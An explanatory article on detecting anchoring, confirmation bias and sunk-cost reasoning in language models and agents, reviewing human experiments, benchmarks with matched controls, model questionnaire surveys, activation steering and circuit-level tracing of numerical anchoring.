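# Anchoring, confirmation bias and sunk-cost reasoning in language-model agents: how they are detected

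## The three biases, and what counts as evidence of them

Anchoring, confirmation bias and sunk-cost reasoning are cognitive biases that psychologists first documented in people. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, defines cognitive biases as systematic deviations from norms of rationality in human judgment. Anchoring means staying too close to the first number that came up. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, and giving it too much weight. Sunk-cost reasoning means continuing with something because of the money or effort already spent on it, even though neither can be recovered.

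Researchers have been looking for the same errors in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and more recently in agents, which use such a model to carry out a task over many steps. An early mistake can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent may base its next twenty steps on a bad first number, rather than a single answer.

### Agents and their traces

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps using tools, such as a search engine, a file reader or a command line. It gets the result of each action before choosing the next. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. If an agent never opens the third search result, the cause may be the model or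 a harness that returned only two results.

An agent's run leaves a decision trace, which consists of its queries, tool calls, results, written reasoning and final answer. In the following example, where both the trace and the bridge are invented, the task is to find the year the Ostrey Bridge opened.

1. Search for "Ostrey Bridge opening year". The top result is a local-history page.
2. Read the local-history page. It gives the year as 1931.
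3. Search for "Ostrey Bridge opened 1931". Two results repeat 1931. The preview of a third, an old newspaper, mentions a ribbon-cutting at the bridge in June 1934.
4. Written reasoning: "Several sources agree on 1931. The newspaper may describe a reopening."
5. Answer: 1931.

The agent's behavior in these five lines could reflect all three biases, or it could reflect reasonable shortcuts. The agent ended on 1931, the first year that came up, which could be anchoring. It put 1931 into its second query and explained the newspaper away without opening it, which could be confirmation bias. By then it had spent most of its steps on 1931, so perhaps it was reluctant to start again, which would be sunk-cost reasoning. But a competent librarian in a hurry might have done the same, because local-history pages usually get such dates right and bridges do reopen after repairs.

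The trace narrows down the possible explanations for the agent's answer. If the true year was 1934 and we had only the answer, we could not tell whether the search never returned the newspaper, the search returned it but the agent didn't open it, or the agent read it without changing its answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, record queries, retrieved documents, opened documents and answers separately for this reason. In the bridge example, the search returned the newspaper but the agent didn't open it. The trace alone does not show whether that was a mistake.

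### Three biases in people

In the standard demonstration of anchoring, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for the group that started from 10 and 45 for the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

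This result is convincing because the wheel gave a random number, which has no bearing on the membership of the United Nations. The two groups should have given about the same estimates, so we can tell that something went wrong without knowing the correct percentage. Anchoring is the pull of an early or arbitrary value on a judgment *beyond what the value justifies as evidence*. A search result that gives 1931 is some evidence, so it should have some influence on the judgment.

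An anchor can also be a person's own intermediate result, which matters for agents because they produce many of these. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from that partial result.

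The classic experiment on sunk costs appears in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), which defines the sunk cost effect as a stronger tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. Arkes and Blumer enrolled the first 60 people who came to the ticket window to buy a season ticket to the Ohio University Theater. After each customer asked for the ticket, the seller charged the normal $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7, in an order randomized beforehand, and described any discount as a promotion. Over the first five plays of the season, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for buyers with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

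The money was gone whether or not the buyer went to the play, and because prices were assigned at random, the groups had no reason to expect different amounts of enjoyment. The price should therefore have made no difference to attendance. The experiment was small, though. The researchers dropped six people who were buying as couples, which left fewer than twenty in each group, and the first-half differences were significant only on one-tailed tests. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, also object that a higher price can suggest better quality. The theatre-goers had already decided to buy, which weakens the objection, but someone who gets $7 off may still wonder how good the plays are.

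In their own experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues told 1,806 online participants in advance which entry prices were possible for a counting game, so that the price a person ended up paying did not indicate the game's quality. Raising the price by $2 lengthened play by 1.1 minutes in a game that lasted about 14 minutes, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations that was borderline statistically significant. Other designs give larger effects, and Staw's 1976 study of business students who kept funding a failed investment belongs to a separate line of work. Still, the sunk-cost effect contrasts sharply with anchoring, which Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, calls "one of the most reliable results of experimental psychology". An agent that hardly reacts to a sunk cost may therefore not differ much from people.

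Confirmation bias covers more than the other two biases. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the human research, Nickerson (1998) describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief or hypothesis. It also includes how much weight people give to evidence once they have it. In biased search, people tend to ask questions to which the answer will be yes if they are right, as many do in Peter Wason's task of discovering a hidden number rule. In biased reading, people interpret the same material differently depending on what they already believe. Nickerson's example is an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off family rated her performance above grade level, and viewers who believed the opposite rated it below. In biased weighing,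 a person understands that a piece of evidence counts against the belief, then finds grounds to discount it that they would never have looked for in favourable evidence.

Nickerson reserves the term "confirmation bias" for people who select evidence without noticing that they do. This excludes deliberate advocacy, such as a defence lawyer's job of collecting evidence for only one side. The exclusion also applies to agents in at least one respect, since an agent instructed to make the best case for 1931 shows no bias by making it.

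### When standing firm is correct

How far should a piece of evidence move a belief? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its simplest form uses odds. Write H for the hypothesis and D for the new observation. Then

**odds on H after seeing D = odds on H before × P(D if H is true) / P(D if H is false)**

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the observation should not change our confidence in the hypothesis, however well it seems to fit.

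Suppose the agent's odds on 1931 were 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, after it read the local-history page. Suppose also that the newspaper preview is three times as probable if the bridge opened in 1934 as it is if the bridge opened in 1931. (The ratio is not enormous because ribbon-cuttings also happen at reopenings.) The preview then lowers the odds on 1931 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Since 1931 is still by far the better answer, an agent that keeps it is reasoning well.

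Staying at 90% would be wrong. A second independent item of the same strength should bring the odds to even, and a third should bring them to 1 to 3, at which point the agent should change its answer. An agent that updates correctly and one that ignores the newspaper entirely give the same answer after the first item, and possibly after the second. They differ only in their confidence, or in how they answer after the third item.

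The two results that repeated 1931 may be weak evidence for that year, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A query that contains "1931" tends to return pages that contain 1931, whatever the true year is, and such pages often copy from one another. Nickerson describes a corresponding habit in people, who ask how well an observation fits their hypothesis but forget to ask how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false. If the agent counted the two pages as independent confirmation, it made an error that is harder to see than leaving the newspaper unopened.

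To show confirmation bias, one has to show that someone underrates unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. Too small a change of mind isn't enough, because people underrate evidence even when they have no reason to favour either answer. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and a third another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so with even odds at the start the correct figures are 8 to 1 and 16 to 1. Most people think the smaller sample is the stronger evidence, and the odds they give are far less extreme than the correct ones.

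### Benchmarks and matched controls

There are good reasons for the other two patterns too. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjust less from an anchor when they are penalized for taking time, and more when they are penalized for errors. This is hard to reconcile with the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. They suggest that anchoring may reflect the rational use of limited time and mental resources, and an agent can also face limits, such as a budget of eight tool calls.

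McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to take sunk costs into account, because past spending can carry information, affect one's reputation, or leave too little money and time for an alternative. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, add that a decision-maker with limited memory may forget why a project looked promising, and a large past investment is then a clue that it did. An agent that has lost the early part of its record is in much the same position.

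To show that an agent is biased, a researcher needs a benchmark of rationality and a matched control as well as the behaviour itself. The benchmark is the answer or choice that an ideal reasoner would reach in the same position. The control is a run identical to the test run except for the one feature that the researcher suspects of causing the bias.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment with both a clear benchmark and a control group. Participants did a tedious letter-counting task to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10, and were then offered a swap for a ticket with a 20% chance of $10. Anyone who wants money should accept, yet 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. In a control group that received the worse ticket for free, 7% kept it. Owning a ticket therefore explains part of the 23%, and the control group is needed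 to show how much the work explains.

Good controls for sunk-cost reasoning are hard to build. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a radar-evading plane. The project was 90% complete when a competitor brought out a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the funds. When nothing had yet been invested and the question was whether to spend $1 million on starting such a plane, only 10 of 60 said yes. Because a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, the researchers ran the control again with $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But starting a $10 million plane costs ten times as much as finishing one. The first control matches the money still to be spent and the second matches the quality of the plane, so the evidence for sunk-cost reasoning depends on both.

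Work on language models uses the same logic. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present every test item twice, with and without the feature that might trigger a bias, and count only the difference. Tests of agents can require matching an entire history. Xiao and Yu compare agents that start with a record of ten failed steps to agents given an equally long neutral record, because a long record might slow an agent down regardless of its content.

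A single trace seldom meets either requirement. Nothing in the bridge trace shows how reliable the local-history page is, so nobody can work out what the odds should have been. There is also no matching trace in which the newspaper came up first. And the agent might have opened the newspaper on another attempt, since model outputs vary from run to run, which is why Anthropic recommends several trials of each task. The main exception is a task that provides its own benchmark, such as when an agent's check has shown that a file does not exist and the agent keeps trying to open it.

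### Pattern, error and process

The statement "this agent is anchored" can mean at least three things, and papers on the subject slide easily between them.

Saying that an agent has a bias can mean that its output shows the pattern, for example that its final estimate moves when the first number changes. A matched control and enough runs can establish this. It can also mean that the pattern is an error, and showing that requires the benchmark as well. Ronayne and colleagues draw a similar distinction for people. They define the sunk cost *effect* as a shift in what people choose after spending resources, and the sunk cost *fallacy* as that shift combined with a mistaken belief that the favoured option is the better one.

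In the most ambitious sense, saying that a model has one of these biases means that the process inside it resembles the one in people. Matching outputs are weak evidence for that. *CogBias* points out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a stable feature of a model's computation from sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Outputs that differ from people's can be more informative. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, took a series of tests in the style of Tversky and Kahneman. Many of its wrong answers were not the ones that people give. It miscalculated, or reasoned correctly and then stated the wrong result. Counting every wrong answer as a bias would have hidden this difference. The same paper reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the earlier bias-related errors on the classic tests.

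Some philosophers would object that calling a language model's biases "cognitive" assumes that its processes are cognitive, which is the point in dispute. *Deflating Deflationism* notes this objection but still takes the parallels with human biases as a hint that models use heuristics at least functionally similar to ours.

A more practical obstacle is that psychologists do not agree on the human process either. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard task, while Teovanović reports evidence that insufficient adjustment plays a role. Anyone who says that a model anchors the way people do has to specify which account of human anchoring they mean.

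## Textbook bias tests given to many models

The broadest evidence on biases in language models comes from questionnaires. Researchers write out a classic experiment as a short question, put it to many models thousands of times, and count the answers that fit the bias. The models use no tools and usually keep no memory between questions, so these questionnaires test models rather than agents.

### How a test item is built

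These tests usually start from a scenario template, a question with gaps to fill in. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of 20 models and 30 biases, used such templates to build pairs of questions. In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company allocating a budget to promote a new service. In the neutral version, the model chooses what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The biased version adds a question before that one, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?", and is otherwise identical. A program draws the number and a language model fills in the job, company and task, so one template yields many items.

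The model answers each version separately. Write a₁ for the neutral answer, a₂ for the answer to the biased version, and y for a reference value. Apart from a sign that corrects for the order of the options, the score is

**m = (|a₁ − y| − |a₂ − y|) / max(|a₁ − y|, |a₂ − y|)**

If the reference value is the anchor, 87, a model that answers 30% in the neutral version and 60% in the biased one has moved from 57 points away to 27 points away, so its score is 30/57, or about 0.53. If the answer doesn't move, the score is 0.

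The neutral version is a matched control. The benchmark is weaker than in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, though, because their participants watched the wheel produce the number. Here nothing in the prompt indicates that the number is random, and a manager asked about 87% might reasonably suppose that someone has a large share in mind.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, left out the neutral version. They tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias but not sunk cost. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 templates, filled each in 25 ways, and presented each completed template at five levels of detail. They tested some models at several randomness settings and collected 2.8 million responses in total. A program matches each free-text response to an answer option classed as biased, unbiased or unrelated.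 Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Alibaba's smallest Qwen2.5 model.

Some of these labels are hard to defend. One item asks whether Benjamin, who dresses casually, or James, who dresses formally, is more likely to be a photographer, with "either" as a third option. Gemma 2-9B, a Google model, chose Benjamin because his baggy designer shirt and tattoos are more common in creative fields. Knipper and colleagues count this as bias. But if photographers dress that way more often than other people, Benjamin's clothes are evidence that he is a photographer, and he is more likely to be one than James.

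The researchers' example of confirmation bias has a similar problem. A patient has a fever, a sore throat and fatigue, and thinks it is flu. The doctor sees possible signs of strep but says it is too early to tell. The researchers count asking for flu medication as biased, although nothing in the example makes strep more likely than flu. The percentages measure how often models gave the answer the researchers had labelled as biased, and that answer is not always an error.

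### Which biases appear, and in which models

Anchoring shows up most clearly of the three biases in these surveys. In the 2024 survey, it averaged 0.39 across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring, 0.12 on escalation of commitment (investing further in a failing course of action) and 0.00 on confirmation bias. Knipper and colleagues also found more anchoring than confirmation bias. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer to about 21% of anchoring items and fewer than 1% of confirmation items.

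Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from the psychology literature to 12 models, 100 times each, in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Six questions test for biases in preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and ten test for biases in beliefs about what is true or probable. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or neither.

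Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs and more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions and mostly human-like on five of the six preference questions. Compared with older models of similar scale, newer models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often on beliefs and about 23 points less often on preferences. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models form statistically correct beliefs.

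GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the anchoring and confirmation bias questions rationally every time, whereas Meta's Llama 3 70B did so 24% of the time on confirmation bias and never on anchoring. Most of the results are close to 0% or 100% because the tests have only one or a few questions per bias. Repeating a question 100 times shows whether a model's answer is stable, but not whether the model would do as well on a different question about the same bias. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so their individual scores don't describe current models.

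The surveys differ on whether larger models are less biased. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models gave biased answers less often, with most of the improvement below 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the Qwen2.5 series, the share of unbiased or unrelated answers rose from 43% at half a billion parameters to 69% at 32 billion, and was still 69% at 72 billion. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between size and bias.

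The two surveys used different models and biases, but the scoring may also explain part of the disagreement. A test without a neutral version gives a model credit for being better at answering questions in general. When there is a neutral version, a very weak model can look unbiased because it hardly responds to anything. Llama 3.2 1B had a surprisingly low bias score in the 2024 survey, and it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests.

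More detail in the prompt helped somewhat. Knipper and colleagues' lowest level of detail gives little more than the question. Higher levels add context, break the task into parts, describe what a good answer looks like and finally supply true background information. From the lowest level to the highest, the average share of answers without the bias rose from 61% to 65.5%. The gain was up to 15 points for availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Results for anchoring and confirmation bias improved by less than four points, mostly at the second level. Results for overattribution, the habit of blaming character rather than circumstances, got worse. Some of the longer prompts also ask for an "objective" or "fair" answer, so the levels differ in more than detail.

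### Changing the activations instead of the prompt

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce bias by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They recorded activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged the model to rely on a mental shortcut or warned against it. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, v. The researchers then steered the model by replacing its activations h with h − αv as it wrote its answer, where α sets the strength of the change. This cut bias scores by 26 to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

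A control experiment in the paper's appendix counts against the conclusion that v represents the bias. Huang and colleagues steered with 100 random directions, and in all eight comparisons the effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of v. For judgment biases, the family that includes anchoring and sunk cost, Llama's bias score fell by 0.121 with v and by 0.111 with random directions. The learned directions did slightly better on average, but most of the reduction seems to come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

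The harm steering does to a model's other abilities is also easy to underestimate. Llama lost almost nothing on 25 benchmarks, but these were run at a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5 to 9%. Its large reductions in bias needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Qwen, steered against judgment biases at a strength of 2.2, lost an average of 19 percentage points on the same benchmarks.

### Models that have read the experiments

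Language models are trained on text that includes the classic experiments, the answers people gave and decades of commentary on why those answers are wrong. This could distort a test in either direction, because a model may reproduce the right answer from the commentary or the typical human answer from descriptions of the experiments. Bini and colleagues took their anchoring question from the paper that reported the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so a rational answer to it may be recalled from training text.

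In one attempt to correct bias, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge risky choices and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three related questions, this lowered the rate of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the rate of human-like ones by about 20, compared with a plain instruction to act as a rational investor. Bini and colleagues suspect that the summary overloaded the models with information. It may also have cued the answers people give.

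*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tests the effect of such knowledge more directly. Each experiment has a named version, where the prompt states which psychological experiment is being run, and a blind version, where the prompt presents the same task as routine work. Each is run with both the textbook content and invented content of the same structure. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, when the prompt includes no persona.

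| Effect (percentage points) | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named | People, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 | 37 |
| Framing | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 | 50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant compares the lengths of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. When gpt-oss-120B went along with the group, it first stated which line was correct and then gave the group's answer instead. That looks more like acting as a participant than misjudging the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

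The framing effect is a stronger preference for the safe option when outcomes are described as gains than when they are described as losses. The effect was larger on the invented content, so the model was not just repeating the textbook figures. It could still have been reproducing the usual pattern of results from framing experiments. Each version also used only one scenario. Anchoring depended on whether the model could already supply the quantity, not on the name.

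These results don't show that a model recognises an experiment when nobody names it. On the blind textbook version of Asch's task, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. The name may simply work as an instruction, and Bose has not yet tested whether a model given the wrong name behaves to match it.

A one-sentence persona could change the results just as much. Describing the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" eliminated conformity in all three models and reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt named the experiment. Describing it as warm and keen on group harmony raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the named textbook task from almost nothing to 46%. Its conformity was only 4% when invented symbols replaced the lines, as one would expect if the model had memorised the original. These personas come close to telling the model what to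 do, so the results are weak evidence about personality, but they do show that a bias score can depend on a line of the prompt unrelated to the task.

Personas also affected how often models refused to answer. In an experiment on favouring one's own group, when the prompt named the study and used the textbook groups, gpt-oss-120B refused to take part in 24% of trials with no persona and in about 2% with either persona. Comparing the remaining answers may be misleading because refusals removed a different share of each sample.

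Bose tested for sunk-cost reasoning by comparing how often the model continued a project with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The difference was zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

However, Bose's prompts state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective, so past spending is unlikely to change the decision. Arkes and Blumer told their students that a competitor had a better plane, but left them to judge what that meant for the project. Bose's result shows that one model follows plain advice to stop despite the money already spent. The model might do worse when it has to judge the prospects itself.

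### What a single turn leaves out

Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, object that studies of this kind often borrow a single experimental setup from psychology and confuse cognitive effects with biases, overlooking the purposes an effect may serve. A more basic objection for agents is that a model answering a one-turn questionnaire does no searching, has no history of earlier steps and has invested nothing.

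A model without search cannot look for favourable evidence, because the question supplies all the evidence. In the bridge example, a questionnaire could test whether a model keeps 1931 after reading the newspaper, but not whether it would open the newspaper. The low rates of confirmation bias in these surveys are therefore weak evidence about an agent that writes its own queries.

The lack of history in these tests matters most for sunk cost. In a questionnaire, the investment is a sentence about an imaginary project, whereas an agent may have pages of its own failed attempts in its context. Bini and colleagues come closer to the agent's situation with a forecasting task, where models predicted a changing number over five rounds and saw all their earlier answers each time. The larger models were about right one step ahead, but five steps ahead they overestimated how strongly the past would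 persist, as people do. The task had no comparison run without the earlier answers, so it does not show whether a model's earlier forecasts influenced its later ones.

A model answering a questionnaire can also reconsider without giving anything up. An agent with two tool calls left has to use one to check another source, which leaves fewer for the rest of the task, so it can be reasonable to keep its first answer.

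Questionnaires are still useful for studying agents because an agent repeatedly calls the same model, and in each call the model responds to text with text, as it does in a questionnaire. If an irrelevant number in a question pulls a model's estimate toward it, an irrelevant number in a search result may do the same during an agent's task. A bias that appears in a questionnaire is worth looking for in agents, though agents may also show biases in longer tasks that questionnaires miss.

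The persona results may apply most directly to agents, because agents commonly run under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that often assigns a role such as "careful senior engineer". If one sentence can remove or reverse an effect in a questionnaire, researchers comparing two agents need to give both the same system prompt. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a difference in bias comes from the model or from the role.

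## Numerical anchors in estimates

Anchoring is the easiest of the three biases to measure, because an estimate is a number and researchers can see how far an anchor moves it. Psychologists also have a standard test and score for anchoring, so researchers can compare models with people.

### The anchoring index

The standard test uses the same two steps as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Participants first say whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor, then estimate the quantity. One group gets a low anchor and another gets a high one. To test a language model, researchers ask both questions in one conversation, so the anchor is still in the context when the model gives its estimate. They use separate conversations for the low and high anchors.

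Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index, from 1995, compares the gap between the two groups' estimates with the gap between the anchors:

**anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)**

If the anchors are 100 and 1,000 and the median estimates are 280 and 640, the index is (640 − 280)/(1,000 − 100) = 360/900, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to estimates of 25 and 45, an index of 20/55, or about 0.36.

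Computing the index doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But without a control group that saw no anchor, the index cannot show whether the low anchor pulled estimates down or the high one pulled them up. Its value also depends on the scale. Some researchers use logarithms, which compare ratios instead of differences. In the example, this gives ln(640/280) / ln(1,000/100), or 0.36.

### The SynAnchors questions

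*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators selected and checked them. The questions are meant to cover facts that models are unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is.

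Sixty of the questions use the two-step test. One is how much water commercial avocado growing uses each year, with anchors of 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic metres and a true figure of 6.9 billion. The other forty questions each follow an unrelated number. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican comes after a mention of a slot machine that stopped on 114.

The researchers put each question to 11 models, usually 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the low and high anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6 on this index. For unrelated numbers, they compared answers with and without the number and counted an effect only if the difference was significant and the average change was more than 20%. The table shows five of the models.

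| Model | Mean index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Larger models and reasoning models were less anchored. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), however, had reported that the stronger GPT models consistently followed numerical hints. The type of hint may explain some of the difference. According to Huang and colleagues, that study used facts and expert opinions as hints, and following an expert is often sensible.

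The smallest models' scores are probably too high. Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign from any negative index before averaging, so a model that moved away from the anchor scored the same as one that moved toward it. Their measure for unrelated numbers also ignores direction, and random variation in a model's answers inflates it.

The two-step anchors also lie between half and twice the true value, so a model that knows nothing about avocados will be roughly right if it stays near the anchor. Its anchoring index shows that it used the anchor, but not that using it was a mistake.

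Prompts designed to reduce anchoring had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to think carefully left the share of anchored questions about the same, at 37% compared with 35% without that instruction. Supplying a relevant background fact raised the share to 51%. Asking the model to set its own criteria before reconsidering its answer lowered the share to 25%, but the same method made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B.

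### Probabilities behind the answer

An anchor can affect a model without changing its answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and these probabilities can change a lot before a different answer becomes the most likely one. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured such changes in six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B.

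In the prompt, researchers tell the model the number where a roulette wheel or similar device stopped. They ask whether, for example, the percentage of United Nations members that are Asian countries is higher or lower than that number, and then ask for a best guess. A program computes the model's probability for each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, rather than having the model write one. It rescales these 101 probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them as weights to average the answers. If a model gave equal probability to 30% and 40% and none to any other answer, its average would be 35%. The program repeats this with the other anchor and compares the two averages.

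The models' training data probably covered the original question on African countries, so Valencia-Clavijo left it out of the overall results. Some prompts also replaced the original anchors, 10 and 65, with other pairs 55 points apart, and higher anchors still generally led to higher averages. With 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was about 7 points, or an index of 0.13. The human figure of 0.36 is only loosely comparable, because it comes from a single question and the models were given several others.

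Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributes to an answer's probability, compared with the rest of the prompt. The prompt has four parts: the opening scene, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. Each of the other three parts can be included or left out, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, the program computes how much adding the anchor changes the logarithm of an answer's probability. The average of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. Valencia-Clavijo averaged this value over all 101 answers and compared the result for high and low anchors.

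The two measures often disagreed. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the average answer but lowered the anchor's Banzhaf value. Averaging the Banzhaf values across answers may explain this. If an anchor doubled the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, the average Banzhaf value would rise, but the model's estimate would stay the same. The shift in the answers' relative probabilities is therefore better evidence of anchoring. Banzhaf values for individual answers would be more useful than the average, because they could show whether a high anchor raises the probability of 60% more than that of 20%.

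### Pathways inside the model

Attribution to parts of a prompt does not show what happens inside the model, so Huang and colleagues examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions where it had shown anchoring. They added noise to selected words in the prompt, then restored the original activations for one word at one layer at a time, and measured how far the output returned to normal. Restoring the activations for words related to the anchor made a difference only in the earlier layers.

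Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring in two Qwen and two Llama models. They turned 100 questions from human anchoring studies into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplies the anchor. The matched control replaces the number in that sentence with a string of Xs of the same length. Both versions have the same options, so the anchor's value appears among them even in the control.

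The measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to options before it converts them into probabilities:

**m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option**

Let m be the natural log of the odds of the correct answer against the anchor. Suppose the correct answer is 27 days and the anchor is 49. If m is 5 in the control and 2 with the anchor, the odds of 27 against 49 have fallen by a factor of e³, or about 20. But 27 is still more likely than 49, so a test that checks only the final answer would record a correct answer both times. On average, the anchor lowered m in all four models. The drop was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (3.7 for low anchors and 7.1 for high ones) and smallest in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (0.1 and 0.3).

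To find out which parts of a model cause the drop, Owusu and colleagues treated it as a network of components joined by connections:

1. Run the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record the signal that passes along each connection.
2. For each connection, multiply the difference between the two signals by the sensitivity of m to that signal. This estimates how much the connection contributes to the drop, without a separate run for each one.
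3. Keep the highest-ranked connections at their control values and give everything else its anchored value.
4. Measure how much of the lost difference in m comes back. The researchers call this share faithfulness.

Across selections of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections had an average faithfulness above 0.91 in every model, while methods that ranked whole components averaged between 0.36 and 0.71. The anchor's effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components rather than on a few "biased" components.

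Low and high anchors mostly acted through the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. In the Llama models the important connections were in earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the Qwen models they were in the middle and later layers. Training a model to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered. For low anchors in Qwen2.5-7B, its own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference, while those selected in the instruction-trained version recovered 29%.

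These results suggest that a single intervention might reduce the effect of both low and high anchors, but that developers would have to recheck it after further training. They don't show that the routes are specific to irrelevant numbers. Owusu and colleagues did not trace a number that the model should use, and a route that carries any number from the prompt to the answer would produce the same results. Blocking such a route would make the model worse at using good evidence.

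### Known and invented quantities

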